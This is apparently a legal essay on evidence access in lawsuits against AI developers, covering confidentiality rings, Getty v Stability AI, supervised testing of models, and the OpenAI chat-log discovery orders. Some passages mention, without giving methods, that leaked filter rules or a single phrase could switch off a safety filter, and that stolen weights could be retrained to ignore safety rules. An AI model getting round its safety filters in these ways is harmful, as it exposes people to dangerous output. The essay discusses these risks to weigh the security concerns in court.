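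The Court of Appeal reviewed the subject later in 2020, in OnePlus v Mitsubishi, a dispute over mobile phone patents. Lambert describes the order that led to the appeal in *Restrictions on the Use of Disclosed Documents*. Mitsubishi and its co-claimant had disclosed 150 documents, and only lawyers and experts could see 35 of them. One group of phone makers asked for its approved representatives to see six of the 35 and explained why they needed them. The judge agreed, on condition that those representatives took no part in negotiations or litigation against the companies whose licences they read. Another group asked for all 35 and got none. The judge also considered the difference between answering an opponent's secret evidence and using an opponent's secrets to build a case. He thought broadly the same principles applied to both, but that the considerations might carry different weight.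 That difference matters to people harmed by AI systems, who will usually be trying to build a case.

The Court of Appeal upheld the order. Floyd, by then a Lord Justice, said it would be exceptionally rare, if possible at all, to bar everyone at a party to the case from seeing documents that were important at trial. The company claiming secrecy has to justify it throughout. How much protection a document needs depends partly on how valuable the secret is, how easily someone could misuse it and how hard the misuse would be to detect.

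### Too many documents marked secret

Foundem complained that Google had marked far too much as confidential and had given way only when challenged. Google denied behaving improperly and said Foundem had also made extensive confidentiality claims. Roth did not decide who was right, but he warned that excessive claims were becoming more common in competition cases and were "wasteful of time and costs". Solicitors should not simply accept a client's view that a document is confidential. They should advise on the proper limits of confidentiality, and investigate if they have reasonable grounds to think the client has claimed too much.

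He also reminded them that the rules already restrict the use of disclosed documents to the case in hand. This restriction seems to be enough for most commercial litigants. *Confidentiality issues in UK competition disputes*, by Hausfeld, the firm that acted for Foundem, says that confidentiality rings are fairly uncommon in banking litigation, for example, even when the information is highly confidential.

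Challenging a confidentiality mark on a document takes far more work than applying one. Under the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Confidentiality Order* (2024), which covered Foundem's claim and three similar ones, a party that wanted a restriction relaxed had to write to its opponent about the particular document and explain why the change was reasonable and necessary. If the opponent refused, the party could apply to the tribunal. The parties had agreed to this procedure, but it required the side that knew less about the document to act first. An injured person probably couldn't afford to send 127 such letters, as a large company could.

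Redactions are even harder to challenge. In June 2026, solicitors for Kelkoo, another price-comparison firm, questioned the redactions in a report on a Google experiment. In *Order (CLA Application)* (2026), the Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted that the questions were reasonable, but it will look behind an experienced solicitor's statement only in exceptional cases. A claimant therefore relies heavily on the developer's solicitor to take Roth's warning seriously.

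Claimants can also ask for too much confidentiality. Kelkoo and another firm asked the Competition Appeal Tribunal to let only outside lawyers see part of their own witness's statement. The tribunal refused and let them serve a non-confidential replacement, according to its *Order of the Chair (PTR)* (2026).

Roth mentioned a European presumption that documents lose their confidentiality after five years unless their owner shows otherwise. The presumption would rarely help in AI cases, because most claims will concern newer systems, and a document's age matters less than whether the developer still uses the design.

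### How the Foundem claim ended

The main allegations that Google had tried to strike out, including those about Algorithm A, remained in the case up to trial. Foundem had stopped trading in December 2016. In May 2023 Roth admitted the Raffs to the inner ring, with restrictions on what they could see and how. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Order of the President (Amendment of LEO Admission Order)* (2025) later allowed their lawyers to email them restricted documents, but the Raffs could not print these and had to delete most copies as soon as they reasonably could. In return for admission, the couple undertook not to work in the field again until five years after the case ended.

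Foundem relied on technical opinions in Adam Raff's own witness statement rather than calling an independent search expert, and Google objected. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Admissibility Application)* (2026) allowed most of these opinions. Raff had a computer science degree and about 33 years' experience of software. His obvious interest in the result affected how much weight his opinions deserved but did not make them inadmissible. The tribunal removed his comparison of traffic to Foundem and a French site because the claimants' economist was already covering that subject. It also cut passages in which the Raffs argued their case or quoted documents at length. Roth, the tribunal's chair, referred to a "massive inequality of arms", even though Foundem had outside funding. Google could easily answer Raff by calling Matthew Cutts, an engineer who had spent many years on its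 search quality team.

In May 2026 Foundem dropped its allegations about Google's advertising system, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Order (AdWords Withdrawal)* (2026). Less than two weeks before the trial opened on 22 June, the tribunal ordered Google to search for more documents, but only in a few people's files and from a three-week period. On 27 July the tribunal dismissed Foundem's claim by consent after a confidential settlement. Its *Consent Order (Withdrawal)* (2026) made no order about costs. After 14 years, no court had decided whether Algorithm A treated Foundem unlawfully. Roth did not blame the parties for the delay before trial. Most of it came from waiting for the Commission and then for Google's European appeals, which did not end until September 2024. Kelkoo's claim was still running in September 2026.

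### Rings for safety filters and evaluation records

AI developers have a stronger reason for secrecy than Google had. A leaked filter design could help someone get instructions for making a poison, and it would be very hard to prove where that person had learned to get past the filter. Under the factors in OnePlus, this justifies strong protection for the design.

It is much weaker as a reason for excluding the claimant from everything. Courts developed these rings mainly for business rivals, and someone who fell ill after taking a chatbot's advice isn't planning to build a competing chatbot. The developer would have to show that a particular document was dangerous in itself. If the claim concerned bad advice about a medicine, a judge might divide the records like this:

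| Record | Who might see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's conversation and the filter's scores for it | The claimant and her whole legal team | They describe her own case and reveal little about the design |
| Staff messages about poor test results | The same people, with unrelated secrets blacked out | They are central to what the developer knew, and embarrassment is no reason for secrecy |
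| Unpublished test questions | Outside lawyers and an expert, with a few examples for the claimant | The test loses its value if the questions leak |
| The filter's detection rules | Outside lawyers and an expert, on the developer's own computers | Other people could use them to get round the filter |

The expert would need the last two records to assess whether the developer took reasonable care. Suppose the filter blocked any answer that scored above 0.90 for danger, and the answer that harmed the claimant scored 0.84. A limit of 0.80 would have stopped it. But if that limit would also have blocked the answers to one in ten harmless questions about medicines, the developer may have had a good reason for choosing 0.90. The claimant can understand this without learning how the filter calculates a score, and her lawyers should be free to explain it to her.

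Google's point about memory is also stronger for some secrets than for others. Nobody can choose to forget a simple trick, such as a phrase that reliably turns a filter off. Few people could memorise 5,000 test questions, so supervised access without copying would remove most of that risk. Model weights need different security because, although nobody could memorise them, anyone with access could copy them.

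### Experts who depend on developers

Finding an expert may be as hard in AI as it was in search. Many of the people who know how to test a large model work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to. Others rely on developers for research money or early access to models. A rival's employee would have the right knowledge, but the defendant would especially object to a competitor reading its files. Academics with no direct conflict may still refuse, as the academics did in Foundem, to avoid damaging their relationship with a company they need.

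Undertakings can deal with part of this. The Raffs could accept a five-year ban because their business had already closed, but a mid-career researcher would almost certainly refuse one. The condition in the Mitsubishi case is a better model because it covered only work in which the secret would be useful. An expert who had read a filter's detection rules might agree not to design or attack similar filters for a year, and remain free to do other safety research. The developer would have less protection than Google got from the Raffs, but filters change in less than five years.

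A judge can also order both sides to share one expert, so that fewer people see the secret. This works well if they can find someone both trust. If the developer has funded half the candidates, the claimant may prefer her own expert with an obvious commercial interest, such as Klöckner, to a shared expert with a hidden one. Either way, experts should disclose their funding, shareholdings and recent job applications before joining a confidentiality ring.

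Few injured people could supply the technical opinions themselves, as Adam Raff did, but the rule that helped him also applies to other witnesses. The tribunal relied on Brendon International v Water Plus (2024), in which the Court of Appeal accepted the opinion of a wastewater manager with almost 39 years' experience on whether a sewer was public. On the same reasoning, a safety researcher who had left the developer could describe the tests she ran on a filter and give her opinion on whether the results were good enough for release. The developer's current engineers could also give their opinions, but the claimant's lawyers would still need someone to tell them what to ask the engineers.

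## Getty Images v Stability AI and access to model weights

After nearly two and a half years of litigation, the picture agency Getty Images dropped the part of its claim against Stability AI that concerned the training of an image generator, because it could not prove where the training had taken place. Anyone could download the weights of most versions of the model, but these could not show where it was trained, because weights do not record who copied a photograph, on which computer or in which country.

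### Why Getty dropped the training claim

Stability AI, an English company, offers Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of photographs from Getty's websites to train the model. UK copyright law restricts copying in the UK, so Getty had to prove that at least some of the copying happened there. The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records that Stability always maintained it trained the model on rented Amazon computers outside the UK.

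In July 2023, before filing a defence, Stability asked the court to throw out the training claim. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused, and the case went to a 12-day trial in June 2025. Cen and colleagues found that lawsuits over automated systems often end before a court considers the merits, so Getty got further than many such claimants.

Stability's evidence had obvious gaps. An IT specialist who had searched for laptops available to the company in the UK accepted under cross-examination that his method was flawed. The judge found that one research scientist was not a candid witness. Stability also decided not to call a former employee who had worked on the training computers, a day before he was due to give evidence. But none of this proved that anyone had trained the model in the UK, and Getty abandoned its training claim shortly before closing submissions. It wrote in a letter that its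 decision "reflects the impact of oral evidence".

The judge did not decide where the training took place, because Stability had not asked her to. In a follow-up High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she dismissed the abandoned claims but required the order to record how they had ended, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on them.

Someone suing over a chatbot should test this kind of evidence well before trial, by asking which machines the developer searched and applying for an order if the answer is inadequate. A claimant is unlikely to win on gaps in the developer's evidence alone. Getty asked the judge to draw adverse inferences because Stability had not called its founder or its chief technical officer. She refused, partly because nobody had tried to find out whether they were available and Getty had not explained in any detail what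 they could have said.

### What emerged about the training data

Every version of Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion image addresses with captions. Stability admitted that one part of the list contained about 12.3 million items from Getty's collection. It also agreed not to dispute that 17 named works had been used to train certain versions. Such an admission costs far less than searching billions of records, so a claimant should seek one before requesting the data.

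Getty also wanted a finding on how many of its pictures the model had learned from, but the judge declined to make one. The list showed which pictures were available, but filters had removed some before training, and nobody had shown how well the filters worked. Getty's witness on the numbers had only a limited understanding of the steps behind them. A person who blames a chatbot's advice on a disreputable medical website would have similar trouble if they had only a list of sites the developer had collected. They would need the records of the final training run, after filtering.

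Stability's model cards, short public summaries of each model version, became less informative over time. The early cards named the training data and mentioned a filter for watermarked pictures, but the cards for the later SD XL versions did not record how the company had trained those models.

Ordinary disclosure produced internal Stability messages that no examination of the model weights could have revealed. In June 2022 staff discussed getting "watermarks out of the dataset" and predicted that people would complain about training on copyrighted work. An email from February 2023 described every model then in development as "not releasable", partly because of copyright problems. According to the High Court, documents like these helped to show that Stability knew or had reason to believe that its training data included Getty's watermarked pictures, scraped without permission.

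Messages were less helpful in proving who had released the first versions. Researchers at a German university had led the work on those versions, using computing power that Stability paid for, and published the weights on their own web pages. Stability's founder had written to potential backers about "our" model, but the judge thought this was how collaborators talk, and held that Stability was not directly liable for that release. Someone harmed by a downloaded model should therefore find out who published that version before deciding whom to sue and whose records to request.

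### What the judge said about the weights

Getty's remaining copyright claim was about the model weights. The law prohibits a person from importing or distributing an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were infringing copies because making them had involved copying its photographs, even though the finished weights contained no photographs.

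Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so downloading a model onto a British computer can count as importing it. Using a model that stays on servers abroad does not count, because the user never receives a copy. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, even briefly, and these weights never had. She described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

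According to the expert evidence, the full LAION-5B collection takes up about 220 terabytes, while the publicly downloadable weights of the first versions of Stable Diffusion fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, about 64,000 times smaller. The file is too small to hold all those pictures, but it could hold a few, since the experts agreed that an image model can memorise a picture that appears many times in its training data and reproduce it almost exactly. Getty did not allege that this had happened to any of its works, and there was no evidence that it had. The ruling therefore leaves room for a claimant who can show that a model memorised something, such as a private medical letter.

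Getty won a narrow trade mark claim over watermarks that appeared on some generated pictures. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point, which she considered novel and important, but refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a key question for the appeal is whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to be an infringing copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took that question to the Court of Appeal in 2026. There was no sign of a judgment by early December.

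A win for Getty would make training records more important in copyright cases, because its argument depends on how a developer made the weights rather than what they contain. The win would make little difference to a person injured by a chatbot, who has to prove what the system did and what its developer should have done about it.

### Five levels of access

Suppose a chatbot tells a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, that he can safely add ibuprofen, and he suffers a serious bleed. He wants to know how often the model gives that answer and whether a reasonable precaution would have prevented it. The table lists what he could ask for, starting with the least intrusive option.

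| Access | What he could learn | English power |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | Which version, instructions and filters produced the answer | Rule 35.9, or a product description as in patent cases |
| Existing test results | How the model did when the developer tested it on drug combinations | Ordinary disclosure |
| Queries through an interface | How a version still on offer answers the same question | None needed if the service is public |
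| Supervised tests | How the exact version behaves under the original settings | An order to inspect property or experiment on it |
| Inspection of the weights | Whether the model memorised something, or how it processes a question internally | Inspection of a document or of property |

Under paragraph 6.1 of Practice Direction 63, a company accused of infringing a patent can already serve a written description of its product or process, with full particulars and any necessary drawings, instead of disclosing documents about infringement. Someone who knows the facts normally has to verify the description and may be cross-examined on it. This saves a lot of searching when the dispute is about how a machine works.

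The paragraph does not apply to injury claims, but rule 35.9 gives every civil court a related power. If one party has information that is not reasonably available to the other, the judge can order that party to write the information down and serve it on the other. The accompanying practice direction requires enough detail about the underlying facts, tests and assumptions for the other side to assess the information's significance. In the warfarin case, the judge could order the developer to explain which filters checked the answer and what each was set to block.

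In an injury claim, however, the description should not replace disclosure. Patent infringement usually depends on what a product does, regardless of what its maker knew, but negligence also depends on what the developer knew or should have known. A description of the filters would leave out an engineer's email warning that they missed drug interactions. Descriptions can also be vague. One Stability witness described the training data so generally in his first statement that he had to write a second.

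Existing test results come through the ordinary search and can save the claimant from having to run tests himself. If the developer's own report shows that the model missed 12 of 80 dangerous drug combinations, including warfarin with ibuprofen, he has most of what he needs. But disclosure doesn't create new evidence, so if the developer never tested that combination, it can truthfully answer that it has nothing to disclose. Rule 35.9 probably doesn't fill this gap either, because it requires a party to record information it has access to, and a result that nobody has produced is hard to describe as accessible.

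As with the diesel cars, general test results may not reflect performance in real use. A high average score on medical examination questions would not show how the model handles a worried patient who mentions his warfarin only in passing.

Getty's solicitors queried Stable Diffusion through an interface to show that it sometimes added a Getty or iStock watermark to its pictures. Each side served notice of the facts it wanted to prove by experiment, the other side replied, and the court gave permission. The court also fixed which versions Getty would test and how it would access them, so Getty did not have to test every version by every route. Most of the versions were available to download, but Getty accessed version 1.6, whose weights Stability had never published, through an online interface.

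Stability argued that Getty had contrived its prompts to get the result it wanted. The experts agreed that some prompts often produce a watermark and others hardly ever do, so the choice of prompt could decide the outcome. An expert in the warfarin case should therefore begin with the man's whole conversation, word for word, and only then try variations.

Getty also collected watermarked pictures that ordinary users had made. Nobody could say that Getty had contrived these, but it could identify the model version behind only six of them. One of the six was made more than a month before the first public release of the version that had supposedly produced it. The judge worked out the version for some other pictures from their dates, but she rejected one that could have come from a different company's model. A screenshot of dangerous advice from an AI model has the same weakness if it does not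 show the version, and the developer's log is the best way to identify it.

The judge was more generous about location. She accepted examples from users who might have been abroad, because nothing suggested that the model behaved differently in different countries. A claimant could use the same argument to rely on a similar conversation with an American user, unless the developer's filters vary by country.

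Queries to a public service also stop being useful once the developer withdraws the relevant version. The High Court said Stability had retired all the versions at issue in the case by December 2025.

In a supervised test, the developer restores the exact version of the model on its own computers, with the original instructions and filters, and the claimant's expert sends it questions without ever receiving the weights. This would answer most of the questions in the warfarin case. If the model gives the dangerous answer in 1 conversation out of 100, 300 runs have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Even at £1 a run, the computing would cost £300, probably less than the expert would charge for a day.

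Part 25 of the Civil Procedure Rules lets a court order that property relevant to a claim be inspected or sampled, or that experiments be carried out on or with it. It is less certain that a model counts as property. In Getty Images, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith was willing to accept that a person can possess something intangible under copyright legislation, but she recognised that the common law generally distinguishes sharply between tangible and intangible property. A claimant could answer that the servers are certainly property and that running the model on them is an experiment. No English court appears to have decided the point for a large AI model. A developer might consent to such an experiment anyway to avoid a dispute over the weights.

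The two sides would need to agree on a protocol covering the conversation to test, the settings, the number of runs and what counts as a dangerous answer. This protects the developer from an expert who tries 50 wordings and reports only the worst answer. The claimant also needs protection, because a developer that records every query can see which of the expert's ideas failed. An independent person could hold those records until the experts exchange reports. The expert's saved work also needs a backup. In the New York Times case, the claimants' data disappeared from machines OpenAI had provided.

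Randomness also makes it difficult to reproduce an output. A user of Stable Diffusion can set a number called a seed, which fixes the random starting point, so that the same seed and prompt produce practically the same picture. If a chatbot's developer recorded a similar setting, the expert may be able to closely reproduce the original answer. Otherwise, the tests can only measure how often such an answer appears.

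A weights file is a document under Part 31 because it records information, but the developer can object that inspection would be disproportionate. That objection should succeed in most injury claims, because supervised tests would give the expert what they need.

Some claims would need more than questions and answers. If the man alleged that the model had memorised his medical records, or had treated his conversation as a test, an expert might want to examine the calculations inside the model as it runs. The expert could do this on the developer's machines too. If the man only suspected that the developer had restored the wrong version, the developer could calculate a digital fingerprint of the file, and the expert could compare it with one recorded on the day of release, because changing even one number in the file would change the fingerprint.

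### The security case for withholding weights

Developers are right to treat the weights as their most dangerous record. The first Stable Diffusion weights would fit on a memory stick, and although the largest language models are far bigger, someone could still carry one out of a building on portable drives. Skilled users can train a downloaded model further on their own data, so a thief could train a stolen one to ignore its safety rules. A court can punish an expert who loses a copy, but it cannot get the copy back. Even an honest expert could lose one, because a university's network is likely to be easier to break into than a leading developer's.

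This argument has no force when the developer has already published the weights, as Stability had for most versions. It is also much weaker against supervised tests, where the weights never leave the developer's control.

Claimants reply that a developer can describe its system honestly without revealing a mistake in it. The best evidence comes from American criminal cases about software that estimates the likelihood that a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. In People v Superior Court (Chubbs) (2015), a California appeal court refused to let a defendant see the source code of one such program, TrueAllele. The defence expert had shown that she understood the program's method, which the court took as a reason to think she didn't need the code. The court also relied on published studies of the program's accuracy.

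In State v Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered access to the same program, TrueAllele. By then, an audit of a similar program, FST, had uncovered a step that left out some of the less informative DNA data. According to Cen and colleagues, the step was not apparent from the program's documentation and was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The New Jersey judges noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven published studies supporting it. Criminal courts have a stronger reason to order access, because the defendant may go to prison, but the risk of an undetected error is the same in a civil claim.

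The FST error was in ordinary source code, so the case supports a request for an AI product's code better than one for its weights. Suppose the medicine chatbot's filter checks only the first 2,000 characters of each answer, and the advice about ibuprofen comes after that. A product manager might sincerely write that the filter checks every answer. Someone reading the code could find the mistake in an afternoon, but searching the weights would not reveal it because the filter is a separate program.

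English courts have experience with disputes over secret code. In IBM v LzLabs, IBM accused a Swiss company of building a rival to its mainframe software by reverse engineering programs that the company's British subsidiary had licensed. Both sides had valuable code to protect, and the claim depended on technical evidence about how the programs worked. In March 2025 Mrs Justice O'Farrell decided the case largely in IBM's favour. To protect source code in such cases, named experts usually read it on a secure computer and print only short extracts, and a confidentiality ring limits who sees them. In the warfarin case, the expert would need only the code that assembles the instructions, runs the filters and delivers the answer.

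A developer or its customer may also argue that the system is irrelevant because a person made the final decision. Cen and colleagues describe a Canadian case, Mehrara v Canada (2024), in which immigration officers used a tool that displayed applicants' details and offered standard reasons for refusal. The court treated the tool as a way of organising information, and the applicant did not get the officers' working notes. By contrast, patients suing the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm that predicted their need for care could continue with a contract claim, because the insurer had promised in their policies that doctors would make the decisions. If a nurse had passed on the chatbot's advice about ibuprofen, the clinic might say that it relied on her judgment. The claimant should then ask how often the clinic's nurses had rejected the chatbot's advice. Two rejections in 4,000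 conversations would make the clinic's argument look weak.

### The three-part test

Cen and her colleagues propose a test for deciding how much access a claimant should get. It starts from seven advantages that a developer usually has:

- the model
- the data used to build and test it
- documentation of design decisions
- logs of how people use it
- expertise
- computing power
- infrastructure, meaning the tools and systems for running tests

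The last three are easy to overlook, but without them the man in the warfarin case could win an order for the weights of a leading model and still be unable to run the model.

Their most useful idea is that one kind of access can often replace another. A claimant who can't have the model might manage with detailed documentation and enough computing power to run tests. If the documentation is poor, the claimant might learn the same things from the logs and the model. The court can therefore ask what the claimant is trying to prove, and let the developer offer whichever kind of access it considers safest.

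The test has three steps:

1. **Need.** Compare what each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has.
2. **Benefit and risk.** The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to obtain equivalent access alone. The risk is the developer's possible financial loss multiplied by its likelihood. Divide the benefit by the risk, and do the same for the minimum access needed to "reproduce the cause of action". The request passes if its ratio is at least as high as the ratio for the minimum.
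3. **Alternatives.** The developer can propose a substitute or extra safeguards. The substitute must be just as useful for proving the point, and must not lower the ratio accepted in step 2.

In an example with invented figures, supervised tests are the minimum the man needs, and building something similar himself would cost him £2 million. There is a 1% chance that a tester leaks the developer's filter settings, in which case the developer might lose £10 million. If he asks for the weights instead, training an equivalent model would cost him £200 million, and a leak would cost the developer £5 billion.

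| | Supervised tests | Weights, 1% chance of a leak | Weights, 0.1% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | £2 million | £200 million | £200 million |
| Possible loss | £10 million | £5 billion | £5 billion |
| Risk (loss × likelihood) | £100,000 | £50 million | £5 million |
| Benefit ÷ risk | 20 | 4 | 40 |
| Result | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Under the test, a judge would sensibly refuse access to the weights if the chance of a leak were 1%, but would allow it if the chance were 0.1%. The result changes at 0.2%, or 1 in 500, and nobody can measure the chance of a leak that precisely. The developer's security expert would say 1 in 50 and the claimant's would say 1 in 5,000, and the judge would have little basis for choosing between them.

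Step 3 should correct this by letting the developer offer supervised testing, which would prove the same thing at a fiftieth of the risk. But supervised testing has a ratio of 20, and step 3 forbids any alternative that lowers the accepted ratio of 40, so a judge reading it literally would have to reject the safer option. The judge could avoid this by giving supervised testing the same £200 million benefit, because it is just as useful to the claimant. That seems closer to the purpose of the test, but it abandons the definition of benefit in step 2.

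The deeper problem is measuring benefit by the cost of building a replacement, because a model's cost is a poor measure of its value as evidence. If the model had cost £1 billion to train and the possible loss stayed the same, the request for the weights would pass even with a 1% chance of a leak, yet the man would learn no more from them about his bleed. Cen and colleagues leave the chance of proving the claim out of the calculation because a court cannot know it in advance and should not prejudge the result. That concern is reasonable, but English judges already consider how likely a search is to find useful documents, without deciding who will win.

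The formula also leaves out the size of the claim, although proportionality in England depends partly on what is at stake. The ratios would be the same whether the man's injury was worth £20,000 or £2 million. Because the formula counts only the developer's losses, it also largely leaves out the strongest reason for keeping weights secure, which is the harm their theft could cause to others. If a criminal used stolen weights to attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm would fall on the hospital and its patients.

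An English judge could use the first and third steps without the division. After confirming that the claimant needs more evidence and could use it, the judge would choose the least dangerous form of access that could prove the disputed point, and consider a more intrusive one only if that failed. A similar approach worked in Zubulake v UBS Warburg (2003), an American employment case about emails on old backup tapes. The judge used a sample to estimate how useful the tapes were as evidence before ordering a large-scale restoration, and made the claimant pay part of the cost.

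In the warfarin case, the developer might first disclose a verified description and its existing results on drug combinations. If it had no such results, the expert could run 300 supervised tests. If the filter failed to block the dangerous answers and nobody could explain why, the expert could read the filter's code. The man would have reason to ask for the weights only if none of this evidence explained how the model and its filters behaved.

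## American lawsuits over OpenAI's chat logs

American judges have ordered OpenAI to hand over far more user conversations than an English judge probably would. In a New York copyright case, they ordered it to give news companies 108 million conversations with identifying details removed. In California, where victims and bereaved families are suing over a school shooting, a judge has ruled that the public may read most of the shooter's chats. English claimants could probably have obtained those chats too, but the public would have waited longer to see them and other families would have found them harder to use.

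### What American claimants can ask for

Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs discovery in both cases. It covers any unprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". The judge considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether its likely benefit justifies the burden and expense.

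Most of these factors resemble the English ones, but neither Part 31 nor PD 57AD lists the parties' relative access to information, a factor that favours someone suing an AI developer. An English judge can still consider the imbalance under the general duty to put the parties on an equal footing.

According to Cen and colleagues, the federal rule once covered anything "reasonably calculated" to lead to evidence, and the narrower proportionality wording is there to stop expensive fishing expeditions. They also cite a warning that the wording gives wealthy defendants an excuse to hide evidence by calling it too expensive to produce. California's state courts, which are hearing many of the death and injury suits against OpenAI, still use the "reasonably calculated" test, which is close to the old English "train of inquiry" test.

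American claimants can also question people before trial. In a federal case, each side can normally take ten depositions, which are interviews under oath lasting up to seven hours each. A company being deposed must choose someone to speak for it and prepare that person on the topics in advance. Each side can also send the other up to 25 written questions. English parties can ask for written information too.

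In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers whatever the result, while in England the loser usually pays most of the winner's costs, although injury claimants have considerable protection from this. An American claimant therefore risks less by suing, and a developer that wins may still have to pay the whole cost of searching its logs. In American copyright cases, however, the judge can order the loser to pay the winner's lawyers.

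### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other news companies and authors brought similar claims, and one federal court in New York now handles them together. The news companies wanted users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI was deleting some of those conversations, usually because the users had asked it to.

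In January 2025 the news companies asked the court to make OpenAI keep everything. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May the company had not said whether it would do so without an order. Wang therefore ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *Order*). The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

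The order covered a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that it affected the free version of ChatGPT, three paid versions and most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or businesses whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI called the newspaper's demand an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, refused to lift the order, according to Law360 (2025).

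The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve deleted chats as of 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep the deleted chats it had already set aside, except those from the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI must also keep preserving chats from accounts linked to a list of web domains, wherever the users are. Most of the domains belong to small news sites, and two are for sites about Liverpool.

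A British user who deleted a conversation in the summer of 2025 and now needs it for a claim therefore can't assume that it was preserved under the American order. An English judge would be unlikely to make such a wide order, because the English preservation duty is narrower. UK data protection law would not stop a developer from keeping one claimant's chats, because the right to erasure does not apply to data needed for a legal claim.

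### How 120 million conversations became 20 million

The news companies first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the engineering cost, which it said rose with every additional record, and proposed 20 million. The news companies accepted this as a first step.

| Date | Number of conversations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| By July 2025 | 120 million | The news companies asked for them and OpenAI objected |
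| Later in 2025 | 20 million | The news companies accepted OpenAI's smaller number |
| 7 November 2025 | 20 million | Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample |
| 15 December 2025 | 20 million | OpenAI did so, with 19 billion redactions |
| 22 January 2026 | 20 million | OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions |
| 9 March 2026 | 88 million more | Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over two older sets |

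After agreeing to the sample, OpenAI proposed to search it and hand over only the conversations involving the claimants' work. Wang rejected this. According to Law360, she said OpenAI had not shown why its "exhaustive de-identification" and the court's existing confidentiality orders would fail to protect its users. She later refused to reconsider. In a footnote, she wrote that OpenAI had either meant to hand over the whole sample and changed its mind, or had removed the identifying details from all 20 million conversations for some other reason, possibly as a tactic. She thought neither explanation reflected well on the company.

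OpenAI (2025) then asked Stein to intervene, arguing that the scale of the disclosure was "irreconcilable" with proportionality. It had a reasonable point about relevance. It said 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did. The claimants answered that even an unrelated conversation could help show what people use ChatGPT for. That matters to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which in American law permits some copying without the owner's consent.

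Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than the people recorded in that case, because they had chosen to share their conversations with OpenAI and the company kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had found no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

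A conversation can identify its user even after names are removed. If a user wrote that she was the only midwife on a small island and was thinking of leaving her husband, her neighbours would recognise her. But removing too much can destroy the evidence. OpenAI used an AI tool to apply its 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 for each conversation. OpenAI described them as "intentionally robust", but Wang told the company that they had made the data unusable. Even the second version hid some of the news companies' own names and web addresses, which they needed for their searches. In a claim about medical advice, a tool that blacked out every illness and medicine as private health information would cause the same problem.

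### Who runs the search

National Law Review explains that claimants distrust a search run by their opponent because the company holding the data controls the software and decides what counts as a match. The claimants cannot check whether the results are complete or test a different theory. But in English disclosure, the party holding the documents normally runs the search. The nearest English equivalent of Wang's order is the rare "keys to the warehouse" order, which lets a party search its opponent's documents itself.

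The English method protects other users better, provided that the search is honest and competent. The news companies say that OpenAI's account of what it could search was neither honest nor competent, and in July 2026 they filed a joint motion asking the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In May 2025 Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI engineer, had stated in writing that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for particular content. According to the motion, OpenAI had by June 2023 already collected 78 million conversations, removed identifying details from them and built tools to search them. It did this for Project Giraffe, an internal programme that studied how often its models reproduced other people's text.

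The claimants first seriously tested Monaco's statements when they questioned him under oath. Wang found that Monaco had not prepared properly for his first deposition, in January 2026, and that his answers and the lawyers' objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). She ordered OpenAI to produce the set of 78 million conversations and another of 10 million. The motion relies mainly on testimony from Monaco's second deposition, in April, but much of that testimony is blacked out in the public version.

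OpenAI denies wrongdoing. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI says the news companies want to avoid proving their case, and that it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery. It also told them in May 2026 that the 78 million conversations had been available for inspection since April 2025. The news companies reply that this makes no sense, because OpenAI was still opposing the request for those conversations in early 2026.

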